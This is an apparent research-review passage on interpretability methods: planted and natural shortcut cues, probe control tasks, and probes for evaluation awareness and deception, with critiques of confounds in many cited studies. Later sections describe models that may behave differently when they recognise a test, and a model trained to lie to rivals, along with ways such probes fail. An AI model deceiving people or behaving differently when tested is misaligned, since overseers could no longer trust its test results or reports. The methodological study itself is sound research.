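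Failures are therefore more informative than successes. If a method can't find a token that determines the answer, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler cue in the same kind of model. A method that does find the token may still miss subtler cues, because this is the easiest test. The result can also depend on the model, since gradient times input would fail this test on BERT and pass it on an LSTM.

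Planting a cue settles in advance whether the model uses it, but with a natural cue this also has to be tested. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) investigated this for BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. In these data, the odds that a pair of sentences is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if the word "never" appears, but that doesn't show that either model relies on the word.

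They had a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a short computer test that a text passes or fails, and kept ten that reliably occurred with a particular label. Another model, GPT-4o, then edited texts to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. A pattern counted as a shortcut if removing it clearly lowered the probability of its label. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

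BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both had the same training data. Neither relied on one of the strongest patterns, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold. Experiments with planted cues don't reveal such differences, because experimenters discard or retrain models that haven't learned the cue.

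The same procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test in two sets of film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, since sentiment words are the intended content there. But the result doesn't show that the model didn't use those words. An edit that removes "terrible" and keeps the review negative has to express the opinion in another way, and a model that relies on that opinion should give the same answer.

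Training that discounted what the confirmed patterns alone could predict raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%. HANS is a crossed test in which two sentences share words but one doesn't follow from the other. This is some of the best evidence that finding natural cues can improve a model, although BERT is small and old and still got about a third of the test wrong.

The individual effects are less certain, because GPT-4o often removed several patterns from a text at once, so a drop in probability may be partly due to another pattern. The procedure also misses cues such as topic and style, which a short computer test can't capture. The evidence from planted tokens is weakest for these cues too, because marking two words can't identify a style.

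## Probes of internal activations that learn surface cues

Researchers use planted cues to test whether a model has learned a shortcut, but a probe can learn one too. A probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples, so it uses whatever in the activations predicts the label. Suppose researchers train a probe to read a reviewer's opinion from a model's activations, using reviews whose punctuation matches the opinion in the text 95% of the time. A probe that used only information about the punctuation would be 95% accurate on those reviews, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the model represents the opinion.

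### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for one such shortcut. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could score well by recognising each word and memorising its label. High accuracy therefore may not mean that the vectors encode grammar.

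"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorise by training it on a control task. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label from the same 45 parts of speech used in the real tagging task, so "cat" might count as an adverb wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, a probe should only be able to learn them by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

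| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large one was much better at memorising. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut to the part of speech.

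Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random labels test only the probe. Judged by selectivity, its prompt-based method would have ranked worst of those it compared, although its other tests contradicted that ranking.

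This control task tests only for word identity, which is its larger limitation for detecting shortcuts. A probe that reads punctuation could pass it easily. Researchers need a control for the cue they suspect, as in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026). Its probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching in early states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position.

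The probes were compared by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed one. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, so the probes had learned more than position.

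### Recognising a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Researchers have therefore trained probes to detect this "evaluation awareness", typically by comparing activations for benchmark questions and ordinary chat. But the two also differ in format, since benchmark questions often include lettered options, which are rare in chat.

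*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) used four groups of prompts to separate format from context. The standard probe was trained only on real benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. Both read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test.

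| Context and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday, casual format | User requests from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyday, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests rewritten by the model DeepSeek-V3 | 94.5% | 7.2% |

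The standard probe had evidently learned the format. It labelled nearly all the reformatted everyday requests as tests and missed every test in casual format. Neither length nor formal tone explains this. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the probe's two training groups, and rewriting the requests in academic language without changing their format had almost no effect.

Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the underlying context once format no longer predicts the label. The paired probe's scores are weak evidence for this, because a prompt's source still predicts its label perfectly. All the everyday prompts, and none of the tests, come from ShareGPT. In the benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the everyday prompts and none of the tests, so the probe could separate them by recognising that model's style. Length may also help, because the tests tend to be shorter in both formats.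 The MuTual lines are shorter than the casual requests, and the real benchmark questions are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests.

Testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule this out, because they come from the same four groups. The perfect score on MuTual is suspicious because the opening line of a dialogue usually contains nothing to show that it belongs to a test. A probe that identifies every one has probably learned what MuTual lines look like. Neither probe labelled any of the 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. A probe that had learned to recognise tests in any format should have caught at least some of them.

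A stronger experiment would use DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the prompts in all four groups and would test the probe on sources left out of the probe's training data.

Models' own judgements also depend heavily on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models classify prompts from Devbunova's four groups as tests or ordinary use. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on a set of ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on the four groups, because it treated benchmark format as a sign of a test, whether or not the prompt came from one.

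### Pairs of paraphrases

Another way to remove surface cues is to train a probe on pairs of nearly identical examples. *Mirage Probes*, from June 2026, does this for models that take images and text. Asadi and colleagues found that these models often answer questions about an image that no one provided. The probes are meant to detect whether a model also answers without using an image it was given.

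As a proxy for this, the researchers ran each question with and without its image and compared the responses. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words. They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty because the image was missing or said the question was impossible to answer. They left out cases that fitted neither description.

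GPT-4o-mini then reworded each question in four ways. If the five versions produced responses of both kinds, the researchers paired one example of each. The two examples share an image and have nearly the same question, so the label should be hard to predict from topic or wording.

The table shows accuracy after training on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the response. The logistic probe uses the activations from the run with the image, and the difference probe uses those activations minus those from the run without the image.

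| Model and benchmark | Words alone | Logistic probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 62% | 75% | 97% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 58% | 65% | 91% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 67% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, VQA-RAD | 59% | 72% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MMMU-Pro | 55% | 58% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MedXpertQA | 45% | 57% | 76% |

The pairs did reduce the surface cues. When the researchers trained on all the labelled examples instead, the words alone scored 68% to 82% on the individual benchmarks and beat the logistic probe every time. With the pairs, the logistic probe beat the words, but sometimes by only one to three points. Those small gains may not be real, since the researchers reported the best of three ways of averaging the activations, and Ovis had only 18 paired examples from MedXpertQA. A version of the logistic probe that read a different part of Ovis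 scored 63% on MedXpertQA, below the 67% for words, which contradicts the researchers' claim that the logistic probe always beat the words.

The difference probe's far more impressive results come from a much easier task. Suppose the topic of a question adds anything from −10 to 10 to an activation, and a statement that the image is missing adds 1. In a single activation, the topic would hide the 1. Subtracting the run without the image from the run with it cancels the topic's effect, leaving −1 if the response without the image contained the statement and 0 if it didn't. The logistic probe never receives the run without the image, so it has to predict what the model would have written without the image from the response it wrote with it.

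The difference probe's result is also close to circular. The researchers assigned the labels by comparing two responses and recorded the activations while the model processed those same responses. A probe that detects "I can't see an image" in one of them has detected the reason for the label, not whether the model used the image when it had one. Anyone with both responses can apply the labelling rule directly and be right every time, so the probe adds nothing as a detector.

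The researchers suggest that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from the text alone and another in which it forms an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. They point out that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text helped Ovis least. Reading the question lowered the log-probability of the right answer there by an average of 0.41, but raised it by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro. They present the distinction as a hypothesis to be tested with causal methods such as activation patching. Replacing each image with one that calls for a different answer would also give better labels.

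### The wording behind a probe

Some probes for evaluation awareness never train on the kind of prompts they judge. Researchers give a model the same tasks framed once as a test and once as ordinary use, average the activations for each framing, and subtract:

$$d=\bar{h}_{\text{test}}-\bar{h}_{\text{use}}$$

The result, d, is a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activation lies along d, the more the prompt supposedly registers as a test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) investigated how much d depends on the wording of the two framings.

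Noël wrote six framings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the tasks the same. Each pair gave a direction for each model. Noël scored each direction by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer, using 400 prompts from SAD, a dataset about models' awareness of their own situation.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether these probe scores rise or fall as models get larger. In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the direction depended on the pair of framings used. One pair gave a correlation of 0.94 between score and model size, while another pair with the same test framing gave −0.82. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. With only four models, a large correlation can easily arise by chance, but each pair's trend was similar on separate halves of the prompts. Positive and negative correlations also appeared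 in two other model families.

The directions also differed with the framing. Two directions built from the same framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Directions built from different framings had a similarity of only 0.37.

More test prompts can't solve this problem. Noël calculates the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

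$$R=\frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}}+\frac{1}{k}V_{\text{framing}}+\frac{1}{n}V_{\text{prompts}}+\frac{1}{kn}V_{\text{rest}}}$$

where k is the number of framing pairs and n the number of sets of prompts. The variance V_model measures how much the models differ overall, V_framing how much those differences depend on the framing, V_prompts how much they depend on the prompts, and V_rest what remains. With one pair of framings and one set of prompts, the reliability is 0.018. Unlimited prompts would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. The low values partly reflect the choice of four related models, which may not differ much. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine pairs of framings.

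Noël also adapted the control task to these directions by randomly swapping which prompt in each pair counted as the test, which makes the resulting directions meaningless. The meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the scores an earlier study published for the four models. A score well above zero is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with such a control.

Wording matters just as much in probes for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B as it processed simple facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the wording explained 71.0%.

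On one set of lies about known facts, the AUROC was 0.374 with the usual instructions and 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. But the improvement is an upper limit, because they chose the best of many instructions after seeing the results on each dataset.

### True answers and required answers

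A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.374 does worse than guessing, which might suggest that a deceptive model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) describes a simpler possibility. It uses a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, that the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Required answer | Does reading the answer reveal the bit? |
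|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No, it gives the opposite |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No, it gives the opposite |

Suppose researchers train a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where they expect the model to be honest. The secret bit and the required answer are the same in both of those rows, so the training data can't determine which of the two the probe learns to read. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, a probe that reads the bit has an AUROC of 1 as a truth detector, and one that reads the required answer has an AUROC of 0. For any probe trained on allies, the two possible scores with rivals add up to one:

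$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}}=1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

If the probe had learned to read the answer, we would expect a truth score near 0, even if the model still represented the bit.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals. Each prompt assigned new letters to 0 and 1, so a probe couldn't succeed by reading the letter the model was about to write. At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, while probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so some of the improvement may not come from separating truth from answer, but their score still shows that the information had not disappeared.

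Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may have just read a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the Gemma model in that experiment was following an instruction to deceive and lied less consistently.

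Aliasing can produce a reversed score, but it doesn't always. In two other models, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 with rivals. Those models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing caused the low scores in earlier studies, including Natarajan and colleagues' 0.374.

### What a sound probe study needs

A sound probe study needs training data in which the property of interest isn't correlated with any likely surface cue. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes close with 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and are similar in style and length. But the test versions can explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so a probe could still learn those words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses ten probes built from different prompts and sentences, which makes it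 easier to notice when a result depends on one wording.

A text-only baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy the words alone could explain. *PRISM* (2026) checked a published probe that detected test awareness in a model's written reasoning with 95.1% accuracy. On the same sentences, a classifier that used only which words were present reached 96.5%, relying mainly on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". The model might still represent that it is being tested, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

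The same check weakens a claim by Nayan and colleagues. When they rewrote prompts from SAD, some models became much worse at recognising tests, but probes of the activations kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the rewrites damaged the models' answers but not their internal representation of a test. But Noël found that word counts alone separate the two classes in the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. One class is multiple-choice questions and the other is real user requests, and rewrites could easily preserve that difference. Running the word-count classifier on the rewritten prompts would show whether they preserve it.

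Activations sometimes add information beyond the surface features of a text. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used probes to find unsafe texts that safety classifiers had missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of them, while a baseline using surface features caught 7% to 56%. The probes were ahead by at least 21.6 percentage points in all six comparisons.

Studies that compare prompts or models should also use the same probe throughout, because retraining it for each condition changes the probe as well as what it measures. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions for the game. New probes trained on allies, one for each of 14 wordings, had AUROCs with rivals ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a fifteenth wording scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, although both were perfect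 with allies.

A probe can also fail when it is applied to a new task without retraining. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the original game to the version with two numbers, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Reporting results for both fixed and retrained probes shows whether a conclusion depends on the retraining.

Testing whether the model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention, such as steering, which adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs. In the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, steering along the direction that identified the bit perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that was only instructed to lie, steering along the direction learned from allies alone had a much larger effect, although that direction was less accurate at identifying the truth. A probe's accuracy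 is therefore a poor guide to how much its direction influences the model.

Changing a model's behaviour by steering along a direction doesn't establish what that direction represents. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for evaluation awareness and raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. But a direction that represented only benchmark format might also change how the model responds. Steering along a direction built from format alone would be a more demanding control than a random one.
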